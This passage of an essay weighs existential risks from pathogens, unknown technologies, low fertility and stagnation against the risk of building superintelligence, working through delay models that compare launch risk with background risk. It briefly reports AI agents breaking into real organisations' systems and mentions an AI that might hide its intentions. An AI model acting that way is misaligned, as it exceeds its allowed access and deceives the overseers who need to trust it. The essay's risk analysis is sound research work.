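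To lower the risk, Bostrom suggests screening staff in some laboratories, monitoring outbreaks more efficiently, and having a few closely watched companies supply synthetic DNA so that nobody else needs a machine for making it. None of these measures requires superintelligence, but they have to work every time, because a single successful attack with a sufficiently bad pathogen could be catastrophic.

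### Weapons nobody has invented yet

Bostrom's paper is mostly about future technologies. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which have mixed effects or do moderate harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

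To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce, but the physicists who first thought of a chain reaction couldn't have known that. If bombs had been easy to make, the secret would have leaked or someone else would have rediscovered it. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people, and hundreds of them could destroy hundreds of cities.

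Some black balls wouldn't depend on malicious people. A weapon could give an advantage to whichever country struck first. A profitable activity could do a little damage each time, as burning fossil fuels does, but add up to disaster because billions of people did it. A technology could also have a danger its inventors overlooked. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere alight, and his colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a test called Castle Bravo would release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had assumed that one of the ingredients wouldn't add to the explosion. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

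His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that the urn contains at least one black ball. That is, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what is forbidden, and the world has no reliable way to make countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

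"Default" here has another meaning. It refers both to a way of organising the world, roughly the present one, and to what would happen if it continued while technology advanced. An accelerationist could easily mistake the hypothesis for the no-AI claim. Filling in the five blanks for both shows how much they differ.

| Blank | Vulnerable world hypothesis | No-AI claim |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Technology keeps advancing and the world stays semi-anarchic | Nobody ever builds superintelligence |
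| Loss | At least 15% of people die, world output falls by more than half for over a decade, or something equally bad | Extinction or a permanent collapse |
| Deadline | "At some point" | Eventually |
| Probability | Extremely likely | Close to certain |
| Alternative | Much stronger policing and global governance | Building superintelligence |

If 15% of people died today, 6.8 billion would still be alive. Bostrom chose this low threshold because he wants to know when a danger would justify drastic political change, and people might accept a great deal of surveillance to save a billion lives. He mentions a stronger version of the hypothesis in which the loss is an existential catastrophe, but doesn't defend it in the paper.

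He calls even the weaker version an open question, though he says it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. He also says that it "does not imply that civilization is doomed", since the world could leave the default condition.

Nielsen thinks people are likely to discover a "recipe for ruin" if science continues under present institutions. By this he means a simple, cheap procedure that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, and he admits that his view is largely an intuition. He suggests that physicists and chemists tend to share it because they have a feeling for how much power is hidden in matter, while many economists don't share it.

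Even so, Nielsen says that if superintelligence were not approaching, he would probably leave the problem to future generations, because people have dealt surprisingly well with the dangers of technology so far. He worries now because he expects superintelligence to speed up the discovery of such recipes. So he accepts much of the reasoning behind the no-AI claim, but it makes him more worried about building superintelligence than about going without it.

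Neither Bostrom nor Nielsen gives a probability for unknown technologies. Ord puts the total risk for the century at one in six, which leaves a few percentage points for hazards other than AI, pathogens and nuclear war. These other hazards include unforeseen technologies, for which any number is mostly a guess.

### What would get the world out of danger

One of the four responses to a vulnerable world that Bostrom considers is restricting technological development. He thinks stopping it entirely is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate forever. But he favours slowing down particularly dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

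Changing people's motives wouldn't help much against weapons that anyone could use. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would lower this risk by only 5% or 10%. The effect is small because we are so uncertain how many attackers a future weapon would require to devastate civilisation. One weapon might need a single attacker, and another might need a million. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale of six powers of ten, halving the number of willing attackers is a shift of only 0.3 powers of ten, so the risk falls by 5%. If the scale covers three powers of ten, the risk falls by 10%.

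That leaves policing and global governance. The paper's extreme form of policing is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI software alerts an officer to anything suspicious. At $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output. Bostrom argues that the danger is one reason in favour of such powers, but he leaves others to weigh it against the reasons against them and doesn't say that governments should build the system. He also thinks it could be too late to start once a black ball had appeared, because the system would take years to set up and there might be only days of warning.

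Superintelligence is not one of the four responses. The technology in Bostrom's example is only a more advanced version of existing cameras and software, which weakens the argument that only a superintelligence could provide good enough policing and governance. The larger obstacle is political. The Cold War superpowers achieved only limited disarmament after decades of effort, even though both recognised the danger.

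### Objections to Bostrom's urn

Ćirković, an astronomer who also worked on the bias in records of past catastrophes, thinks the image of drawing balls at random from an urn makes technology look more mysterious than it is. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes a map of possible technologies and the steps that lead to them, so that people can find the black balls in advance and leave them alone. He compares this to repairing a car, which looks hopeless to a driver who doesn't know what the thousands of parts do but is routine for a mechanic who understands how they fit together.

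But mechanics work on machines that somebody has already designed and built. In a 1933 speech, the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who knew as much about the atom as anyone, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech, was annoyed by it, and thought of the chain reaction. A map drawn by the leading experts a day earlier would have missed it. An incomplete map can't rule out surprises, but it could still be worth having, since Bostrom himself can name some research that is best left alone, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers.

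Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule and ideology produce many of the people willing to destroy civilisation, so constant surveillance might create some of the attackers it is meant to catch. He illustrates this with a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel isn't evidence of how people become terrorists. Bostrom's arithmetic also suggests that the risk would change only a little if the number of such people fell, or if surveillance doubled it.

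The LessWrong essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* starts from Bostrom's remark that a period of vulnerability can end when people invent a protection. Better vaccines, protective equipment or changes to the human immune system could make an engineered disease less dangerous without anyone having to watch every laboratory. The essay argues that free and rapid research is the best way to find such protections, partly because regulators who try to hold back a danger may also hold back the remedy. A ban on laser enrichment of uranium, for example, would stop companies from using it to make fuel for power stations, but North Korea would ignore the ban.

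The argument assumes that every dangerous technology has an antidote, and that people will find it soon enough. Nielsen allows for "dominant" recipes for ruin, which are extremely hard to defend against whatever else people have invented. If one exists, more research could bring the danger closer without bringing a defence. The two sides can't use the past to settle whether one exists, because a civilisation that had not yet found one would have the same history either way.

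If antidotes exist, ordinary researchers might find them, and humanity could survive without superintelligence. If no antidote exists, a superintelligence couldn't find one either. It could still prevent disaster by stopping people from using the weapon, but Bostrom thinks governments could do that too. Anyone defending the no-AI claim therefore has to argue that human researchers would be too slow or human governments too weak, even after centuries of trying.

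The essay's other main objection is that a global surveillance state could increase existential risk overall. Bostrom concedes much of this, writing that a sufficiently bad ideology or interest group that captured a world government might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. A permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, even if humanity survived. A world without superintelligence could therefore avoid the outcome in the no-AI claim and still lose most of its future.

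### What forecasters said in 2022

The largest attempt to estimate these dangers together was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part in 2022, in four stages over four months. They included experts on the hazards and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. The organisers rewarded participants for persuading others as well as for accuracy, hoping that the two groups would learn from each other.

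The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a global catastrophe, which includes disasters that most people would survive, the figures were 20% and 9%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's mind.

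A reader commenting under the announcement compares the superforecasters' medians for particular hazards with Ord's estimates. The two sets of figures measure slightly different things, since Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over a century ending in 2120.

| Source of risk | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% |
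| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 3% |
| AI | 0.38% | 10% |
| All sources | 1% | About 17% |

For engineered pathogens, Ord's figure is 300 times the superforecasters'. The same reader finds it odd that the experts gave nuclear war a 0.55% chance of causing extinction, which is more than five times Ord's figure for the broader category. The reader thinks even the superforecasters' number is too high.

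If we subtract the AI risk from the superforecasters' total, about 0.6% remains for everything else, though this is only a rough figure because medians don't have to add up. At that rate, humanity would have a 50% chance of lasting about 9,000 years. Even at the experts' 6%, which includes AI, it would have a 50% chance of lasting nearly 900 years. These forecasts give little support to the view that other hazards will soon destroy humanity.

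Both sets of figures may be unreliable. About 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. More than half of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. The wording of the questions could also have affected the estimates. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected the tournament's participants to be less sensitive to this, but nobody had yet tested them.

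The forecasts are also old, since participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared their short-term predictions with outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

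Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with how dangerous a participant thought the long-term future was. The results therefore don't show that the experts' gloomier view of extinction was the better one. Both groups were too optimistic about technology to capture carbon dioxide and make clean hydrogen. Their mistakes about AI do make their other forecasts less reliable, since anyone who expected slow progress in AI would have given little weight to its effects on biology or war.

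### How long a low birth rate would take to empty the world

Some people who fear a future without AI worry about gradual decline. Alexander listed falling birth rates among the things that could ruin such a future, and a population that never replaces itself eventually dies out. It is easy to calculate how long this would take if the birth rate never recovered.

Suppose that women everywhere have 1.5 children on average, now and forever. A population needs about 2.08 to replace itself, because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children. Each generation is then 1.5 ÷ 2.08, or about 0.72 times, as large as the one before. Starting from 8 billion people, the population after *n* generations is

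8,000,000,000 × 0.72^*n*

With 30 years to a generation, it falls like this:

| Generations | Years | People |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 210 | 800 million |
| 21 | 630 | 8 million |
| 30 | 900 | 420,000 |
| 40 | 1,200 | 16,000 |
| 48 | About 1,450 | About 1,000 |

The world had about 800 million people in 1750 and roughly 8 million ten thousand years ago. For the first six centuries of this decline, then, the population would remain within the range humanity has already lived at. A small population isn't necessarily doomed, although people who depend on modern industry might find it much harder to live in such small numbers than their ancestors did.

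The weakest assumption is that the birth rate never changes for anyone. If 1% of people belonged to communities in which women have 2.5 children, and their descendants did the same, these communities would grow by a fifth in each generation while everyone else declined. After nine generations, or 270 years, they would make up half the population, and the total would bottom out at around 800 million before rising again. Descendants often abandon their parents' customs, so this scenario, like the table, is not a forecast. But for low fertility to cause extinction, every group, including the most traditional ones, would have to keep having too few children for more than a thousand years, and every government would have to fail to find a way to help people have more.

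### Stagnation and failing institutions

A shrinking population could do harm long before it threatened extinction. Fewer workers would have to support more old people, and fewer scientists would be making discoveries. The other kinds of decline included in Alexander's 50%, such as stagnation and decaying institutions, are similar harms, because a country can be poor and badly governed for generations without endangering the human species.

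Alexander's forecast also assumes that people give up not only AI but every other invention powerful enough to change their course. In the Astral Codex Ten post, he says he doesn't usually worry about these trends because he expects technology to "flip the gameboard" before they become critical. The only technology he knows of besides AI that could do this is genetic enhancement, and he thinks governments would be even more likely to ban it. Anyone who thinks ordinary medicine, energy and better politics could also change these trends has less reason to share his pessimism.

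Decline could still contribute to extinction by making other hazards worse. A failing state might lose control of its nuclear weapons or stop monitoring dangerous laboratories. This argument is reasonable, but nuclear war or a pathogen would be the direct cause of extinction, so the argument needs an estimate of how much decline would raise those risks. Decline could also lower some of them. In Bostrom's story about easily made bombs, the destruction might stop once society became too poor to build more, although people would remember how to make them and could start again after society recovered.

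Permanent stagnation, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe, is the hardest case to classify. Someone might argue that never building superintelligence counts as permanent stagnation, so a future without it is a catastrophe by definition. That would make the no-AI claim trivial, since it would be true even without a war or plague. The argument also goes beyond Bostrom's, which is about giving up nearly all invention, because a civilisation that went without one technology could still make discoveries in every other field.

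### Which world is the one "without AI"?

The no-AI claim is about a world without superintelligence, but that world would still have today's AI systems, and perhaps much better ones. Today's systems already affect the other hazards. Nielsen's list of possible disasters includes attacks on computers that control power grids, banks or nuclear weapons. The Hugging Face incident showed that by July 2026, AI agents far short of superintelligence could break into the systems of real organisations.

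Even an aligned AI system could increase these risks. Nielsen points out that a powerful system could do great harm by perfectly obeying a doomsday cult. He is writing about superintelligence, but the point applies to any system that gives people knowledge or skills they would otherwise lack. In biology, the added risk depends on what attackers are missing. A chatbot could help a great deal if they lack instructions, but it might help much less if they lack hands-on skill, equipment or the patience to repeat a failed experiment.

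The same abilities are useful for defence. Software that finds weaknesses in computer systems lets their owners fix them, and AI could help scientists spot an outbreak early or design a vaccine. Ćirković expects AI to take on more of the heavy computation needed to map future technologies. Bostrom imagines a panopticon in which AI would recognise suspicious behaviour, but that AI would also give a government enormous power over its citizens. He also lists AI, alongside biological weapons and swarms of armed drones, among the technologies that might turn out to be a black ball.

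Because present AI both increases and reduces these hazards, an estimate of the danger "without AI" has to specify when AI stops improving. If progress stopped today, attackers and defenders would keep the tools they now have. If companies went on improving specialised systems but never built a superintelligence, both sides would get better tools, and the danger could rise or fall. The tournament's participants forecast the future they expected, with whatever AI they thought likely, so their forecasts don't describe either of these worlds.

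The distinction also affects whether a danger is a reason to build superintelligence sooner. Suppose engineered pandemics are becoming more likely because AI makes biology easier. That increases the background risk while humanity waits for superintelligence, so an accelerationist might cite it as a reason to hurry. But part of that risk comes from developing AI, and hurrying could increase it further. The accelerationist therefore has to show that superintelligence would protect people from such a pandemic before earlier AI systems helped cause one.

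A world that deliberately went without superintelligence forever would also have to be unusually well governed. Alexander notes that computers and training methods keep improving, so eventually people could train advanced AI on a laptop. A ban would then have to cover more and more ordinary machines in every country. A world able to enforce such a ban would have gone a long way towards leaving Bostrom's semi-anarchic condition, and it could use some of the same powers against people making weapons. It might still miss a pathogen, because monitoring computers doesn't reveal everything that laboratories make. But anyone who argues that humanity would be too disorganised to survive without superintelligence has to explain how such a disorganised world could stop everyone from building it.

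## How to compare the risk of building superintelligence with the risk of waiting

A delay adds only the background risk for the years it lasts, though people who compare these risks often treat it as if it meant never building superintelligence. If the background hazards carry a constant risk of 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay adds a risk of about 1%. Only an aligned superintelligence would remove those hazards, though people often assume that any superintelligence would. If launching one carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, people get its protection only in the other 80% of cases.

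Someone who avoids both mistakes can accept the AI claim and the no-AI claim and still see no reason to hurry. Suppose launching superintelligence today would carry a 90% risk of existential catastrophe, twenty years of safety research would reduce that risk to 50%, and the background risk stays at 0.1% a year until somebody launches an aligned superintelligence.

| Choice | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
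|---|---|
| Launch today | 10% |
| Launch in 20 years | 49% |
| Never launch | Close to zero in the long run |

The no-AI claim is a reason to reject the last row, but not a reason to launch today rather than in twenty years. Launching today avoids a 2% background risk but adds 40 percentage points to the risk from AI.

### When waiting pays

Humanity has to survive the wait and then survive the launch. Let *h* be the background hazard rate, the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from everything except superintelligence, and let *p*(*T*) be the risk of catastrophe from a launch in year *T*. The chance of surviving both is

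e^(−*hT*) × (1 − *p*(*T*))

Each year of waiting lowers the first factor by a fraction *h*. If safety research is making progress, waiting also raises the second factor. Write −*p*′(*T*) for the speed at which the launch risk is falling in year *T*. Differentiating the logarithm of the formula shows that waiting improves the overall chance of survival for as long as

−*p*′(*T*) / (1 − *p*(*T*)) > *h*

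Suppose the launch risk is 20% and another year of research would lower it to 19%. The chance of a successful launch would rise from 80% to 81%, a relative improvement of 1.25%. The extra year is therefore worthwhile if the background risk is below about 1.25% a year.

This comparison assumes that a successful launch ends all background risk and that a failed one causes extinction. If an aligned superintelligence removed only half of the background risk, a year's delay would add about half as much risk, and it would make sense to wait longer. If people could recover from some failed launches, it would make sense to launch earlier. The comparison also assumes that somebody can choose the launch date, and it counts only survival, which leaves out the benefits people would miss during a delay.

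### A worked example

Suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and falls continuously at a rate of 5% of its current value a year, so that

*p*(*T*) = 0.2 × e^(−0.05*T*)

The best moment to launch is when the two sides of the rule are equal, which happens when the launch risk has fallen to *h* / (*h* + 0.05). The table gives the result for three background risks. The lowest is Ord's estimate for natural hazards. The middle one adds up to a little under 10% a century. The highest is equivalent to 50% a century, the figure Alexander gave for a broader set of losses.

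| Background risk per year | Best delay | Launch risk by then | Chance of survival with the best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 184 years | 0.002% | 99.98% |
| 0.1% | 46 years | 2% | 94% |
| 0.69% | 10 years | 12% | 82% |

An immediate launch would give an 80% chance of survival in every row. With a background risk of 0.69% a year, the best delay raises that chance by only two percentage points, so someone who accepts that estimate of the risk has little reason to care much whether the delay is a decade longer or shorter. An immediate launch would be the best choice only if the background risk were above 1.25% a year, or roughly 71% a century.

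Most of the benefit of delay comes early. With a background risk of 0.1%, a ten-year delay raises the chance of survival from 80% to 87%, and a twenty-year delay raises it to 91%. The remaining 26 years add only about three percentage points.

The starting risk affects how long people have to wait before launching a system, but not how safe the system should be at launch. If the launch risk started at 90% instead of 20%, the best delay in each row would be 30 years longer. An immediate launch would then make sense only if the background hazards had about a 36% chance of destroying humanity in the first year.

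Bostrom traces this kind of comparison to a minimalist model that Binder posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021. In that model, if the background risk is constant, people should eventually launch however dangerous the system is, because never launching makes extinction certain. But if waiting can make the launch risk low, they should wait. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and the launch risk falls by a tenth of its value each year, they should launch when the launch risk reaches about 1%.

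A government that sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war might use that number as the model's background risk, although most such wars wouldn't cause human extinction. It would then accept a launch risk of about 9%. That could be a rational way to protect itself, but it could also mean launching much too early for everyone else.

### If safety research makes little progress

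The delay rule depends on how fast research lowers the launch risk, which nobody has measured. The next table varies the speed of safety progress while holding the background risk at 0.1% a year and the starting launch risk at 20%.

| Yearly rate of decline in launch risk | Best delay | Launch risk by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 years | 0.5% |
| 5% | 46 years | 2% |
| 1% | 79 years | 9% |
| 0.4% or less | None | 20% |

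The best delay is shorter when progress is fast, because researchers finish most of the useful work early, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

If progress started well but stopped completely after ten years, the launch risk would stay at about 12%, and every further year of waiting would only add background risk. The best choice would then be to launch as soon as people knew that research had stalled, though it could be hard to tell a permanent stall from a few bad years.

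When nobody knows whether a delay will help, we can compare the loss from a wasted delay with the gain from a useful one. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, ten years without any safety progress would lower the chance of survival from 80% to 79.2%, whereas ten years of progress at 5% a year would raise it to 87%. A ten-year delay is then worthwhile if the chance that research progresses at that rate is a little over 10%. With a background risk of 0.69% a year, a wasted delay would lower the chance of survival to about 75% and a useful one would raise it to only 82%, so the chance of progress would have to be almost three in four. An accelerationist therefore needs evidence that the near-term background risk is high, because when it is low, even a small chance of making AI safer justifies a ten-year delay.

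What people do with the time also matters. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Gan models the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that moving from the first to the second would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan divides the danger into a state risk from running the most advanced system and a step risk from training a stronger one. The step risk depends on how much stronger the new system is.

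In this model, slowing down without learning anything about safety would increase the total risk, because the state risk would last longer and the step risk would be unchanged. If a company used all its computing power to serve customers during a pause, it would learn about safety at half its usual rate. If it instead moved the computing power it normally spends on stronger systems to safety research, it would learn at about 2.2 times the usual rate. Two pauses of the same length could therefore differ more than fourfold in how much safety knowledge they produce.

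In Gan's numerical example, a one-year pause at the start of the period reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's estimate of 40% under a strict safety regime, so the result isn't evidence that a real pause would do so well. But the example does show why an early pause could add very little risk of its own. It holds development for a year at the level of the first systems in the period, which are much less dangerous than the last ones.

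Gan also considers a more extreme plan, in which a company spends a year using all its computing power for safety, then follows its normal development schedule a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can keep to the schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. The risk of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as in the main example. But the company would have no computing power left for its customers for 30 months, so it seems very unlikely that one would volunteer.

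Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after the first system capable of becoming a superintelligence exists but before anyone deploys it at full scale. Researchers could then test the real system instead of guessing about it, and could use it to help with their work. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then diminishing returns. If he is right, a year's pause at that stage could improve safety more than several years' pause now. But developers would have to pause when they had the most to gain from continuing.

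### If a pause makes AI more dangerous

If the launch risk rises during a pause, waiting makes humanity less safe even when the background risk is zero. McAleese worries about a "hardware overhang", a stock of cheap and powerful computers that accumulates before superintelligence exists. More organisations could then afford to build it, including small teams without safety staff, and getting them all to cooperate would be harder. He suggests also slowing hardware development, so that only a few large and visible laboratories could build superintelligence when it first became possible.

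Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could move AI development from civilian companies to military projects, which would be more secretive and put more effort into destructive uses. A pause that came too early could also seem pointless and make people less willing to accept one later, when it would help more.

In the worked example with a background risk of 0.1%, ten years of research lower the launch risk from 20% to about 12%. The side effects of the pause would have to push the launch risk back above 19% to cancel the whole benefit. That is possible, but an accelerationist has to argue that the side effects would be about that large, not just list ways a pause could go wrong.

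A pause might also never end, as Matthew Barnett warned in the debate that Alexander summarised. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Barnett gives a 10–50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date will delay advanced AI by more than ten years. One of his examples is Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every German nuclear plant. He thinks an AI pause could easily go the same way if developers had to prove that a system was safe before the pause could end, which nobody knows how to do for an AI that might be hiding its intentions.

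Such a pause need not last forever, and Barnett doesn't find a permanent one particularly plausible. He estimates that it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with computation that cost about $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if an international ban raised hardware prices tenfold, they could return to their old level in about a decade. He thinks keeping the ban going for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, which could itself do lasting harm.

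If the no-AI claim is true, a pause that becomes permanent is fatal. In the worked example, a ten-year pause raises the chance of survival from 80% to 87% if it ends on time, so it would do more harm than good if it had more than an 8% chance of becoming permanent or of producing a permanent tyranny. If the AI claim is also true, humanity can accept a much larger chance of a permanent pause. With a launch risk that starts at 90% and falls at the same rate, ten years of research raise the chance of survival from 10% to 45%, and the pause would be worth trying unless it had more than a 78% chance of becoming permanent.

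### McAleese's comparison

In 2022, McAleese compared the two risks using rough estimates. He guessed that the risk of launching superintelligence that year was 50%, and supposed that each year of alignment research would lower it by about one percentage point. In effect, he was guessing that alignment would take about 50 years to solve.

The risk added by a year's delay depends on which other hazards one counts. Natural hazards alone add only 0.0001 percentage points a year by Ord's estimates, so a delay would remove about 10,000 times as much risk as it added. McAleese then includes nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics, which raises the total to about 0.003 points a year. A delay would still remove some 300 times as much risk as it added. He writes that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait 1,000 years for superintelligence without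 accumulating much risk. At his rate, the total over that time would be about 3%.

McAleese uses Ord's estimates of the other human-made risks this century: 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen dangers and 1 in 50 from other dangers. Together they total about 8%, nearly as much as Ord's 10% for AI. McAleese considers these risks the strongest argument for building superintelligence sooner. If an aligned superintelligence arrived before the other dangerous technologies, it could help people handle them safely, and humanity would face one great danger instead of several. He calls this the reordering strategy.

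Its weakness is that hurrying leaves less time for alignment research. Suppose a technology with an 8% risk of catastrophe is about to appear when the launch risk has fallen to 25%. Launching superintelligence immediately gives a 75% chance of survival. If people wait, they have to survive the new technology first, but another seven years of research at McAleese's rate would bring the launch risk down to 18%. Their overall chance would then be

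0.92 × 0.82 = 0.754

or about 75%. If they wait longer than seven years, they do better than they would have done by launching early. Reordering therefore works best if developers would have been ready to launch within a few years anyway.

McAleese prefers Bostrom's policy of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which would let people delay superintelligence while preparing for the other dangers. He acknowledges that this would take a great deal of cooperation, which a war or worse relations between the major powers could make much harder to achieve.

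His method slightly underestimates the value of waiting. He compares a one-point reduction in AI risk directly with the background risk, but when the chance of a successful launch is only 50%, a one-point reduction raises that chance by 2% in relative terms. The 8% risk from new technologies, spread evenly over the century, is about 0.09% a year. On these figures, a delay would still be worthwhile at first even if safety research were only a twentieth as effective as he guessed. His guess about safety progress therefore doesn't have to be very accurate for his conclusion to hold, although the research could have no effect, and the danger from new technologies won't be spread evenly over the years.

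He doesn't conclude that people should wait for centuries, because easy safety gains will probably run out while the chance of another dangerous invention keeps growing. At some point, another year of waiting would add more risk than it removed.

### The argument that growth shortens the danger

The comparison so far assumes that the background risk doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster progress can lower the total risk by shortening the time humanity spends in a dangerous stage. In the simplest version of their model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. At a dangerous level, people may know how to build nuclear weapons but not how to deter their use, or how to make a deadly virus but not a vaccine. The risk from each level is the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years people spend there, so faster progress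 means less total risk.

Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage that carries a 0.1% risk of destruction each year. The total risk is 9.5% if the stage lasts 100 years and 4.9% if it lasts 50. If technology stopped advancing partway through, the risk would never end and humanity would almost certainly be destroyed eventually. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, and it resembles the no-AI claim.

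Wealth might also reduce the risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes an earlier model by Aschenbrenner, in which a larger economy carries a higher yearly risk but a rich society also chooses to spend much more on safety. Faster growth raises the yearly risk for a while but brings the safer period sooner, so the total risk over time can be lower. Economists call this rise and fall in risk a Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern they have proposed for pollution.

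The argument is about general technological progress and is weaker as an argument for accelerating AI in particular. Trammell and Aschenbrenner separately consider risks that come from the act of developing something new, such as building an AI with unknown but immediate effects. In the simplest case, each discovery carries the same risk whether it comes early or late, so hurrying does not directly reduce the total risk. Hurrying can increase the total if doing several dangerous experiments at once is worse than doing them one after another, though a richer society might still offset this by spending more on safety.

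Suppose an aligned superintelligence would end the 100-year stage from the earlier example, but launching one carries a 20% risk. Launching after 100 years gives a total risk of about 28%, and launching after 50 years gives about 24%. If rushing raised the launch risk from 20% to more than 24%, the earlier launch would no longer have the lower total risk.

Their result also depends on how safety policy develops. If people take more precautions as they become richer, faster growth brings those precautions forward. But some precautions, such as negotiating a treaty or learning how an AI system works, may simply take time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is proportional to the level of technology, but safety policy reduces it in proportion to the square of elapsed time. If technology grows slowly enough, the total risk is finite and humanity may survive forever.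 If technology grows too fast for the policy to compensate, the total risk is infinite and extinction is certain.

The December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper concludes that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Someone could accept this and still want superintelligence to arrive later, since growth can also come from other sources.

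In a 2019 discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter doubts that wealth would make people cautious. Countries may develop dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, and this fear doesn't go away as they become richer. The objection seems especially strong for AI, where companies and governments often cite competition as a reason not to slow down.

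### Thorstad's doubts that the danger will pass

The growth argument and the delay rule both assume that humanity can reach a much safer period. Many people who work on existential risk believe that we live in a "time of perils", meaning that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) examines how much depends on this belief.

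If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity will survive about four more full centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk would raise the average to five. If the risk were 1% in every century, removing this century's risk would raise the average from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, so believing that the risk is high doesn't by itself make it more valuable to reduce this century's risk. To gain millions of years, people need the later risk to fall as well.

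Thorstad regards Aschenbrenner's model as the best argument that risk will fall as society grows richer, according to *Summary*, a digest of his later article on the subject. But he objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the worst risks plausibly come from new technology. A rich society can choose to consume less in exchange for safety, but that doesn't mean it will stop discovering dangerous things.

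Superintelligence might end the time of perils, but that claim needs its own argument. Even with an aligned superintelligence, people could still have conflicts, and inventions more dangerous than any we have now. If the yearly risk stayed as high as before, a launch would add its own risk without lowering the yearly risk, so people would have no survival-based reason to launch at any date. Thorstad's doubts therefore weaken the case for hurrying. They also reduce the value of delaying for safety, since avoiding one catastrophe wouldn't secure a very long future.

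### Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste"

The delay rule counts only the chance of survival. Bostrom gave the best-known reason for this in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a paper on delayed technological development. A civilisation that spread through the galaxies could support an enormous number of people, so each year of delay wastes an enormous number of possible lives. Bostrom still concluded that, for a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible, even a tiny improvement in the chance of reaching that future is worth far more than reaching it sooner.

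Nick Bostrom wrote in "Astronomical Waste" that reducing existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years, because the resources of the galaxies would last for billions of years and ten million years is only 1% of one billion. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers usually use the phrase to mean the loss of the whole future, rather than its original meaning of the loss from delay.

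Ten million years isn't a sensible length for a pause on AI, because the one-point reduction in risk has to be what is left after counting the risks people face while they wait. At Ord's rate for natural hazards alone, those risks would add up to a full percentage point in 10,000 years, and at 0.1% a year they would do so in ten. The idea that survival matters more than speed does carry over to AI.

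Barnett objects that Bostrom's conclusion relies on four assumptions, none of which he finds overwhelmingly compelling:

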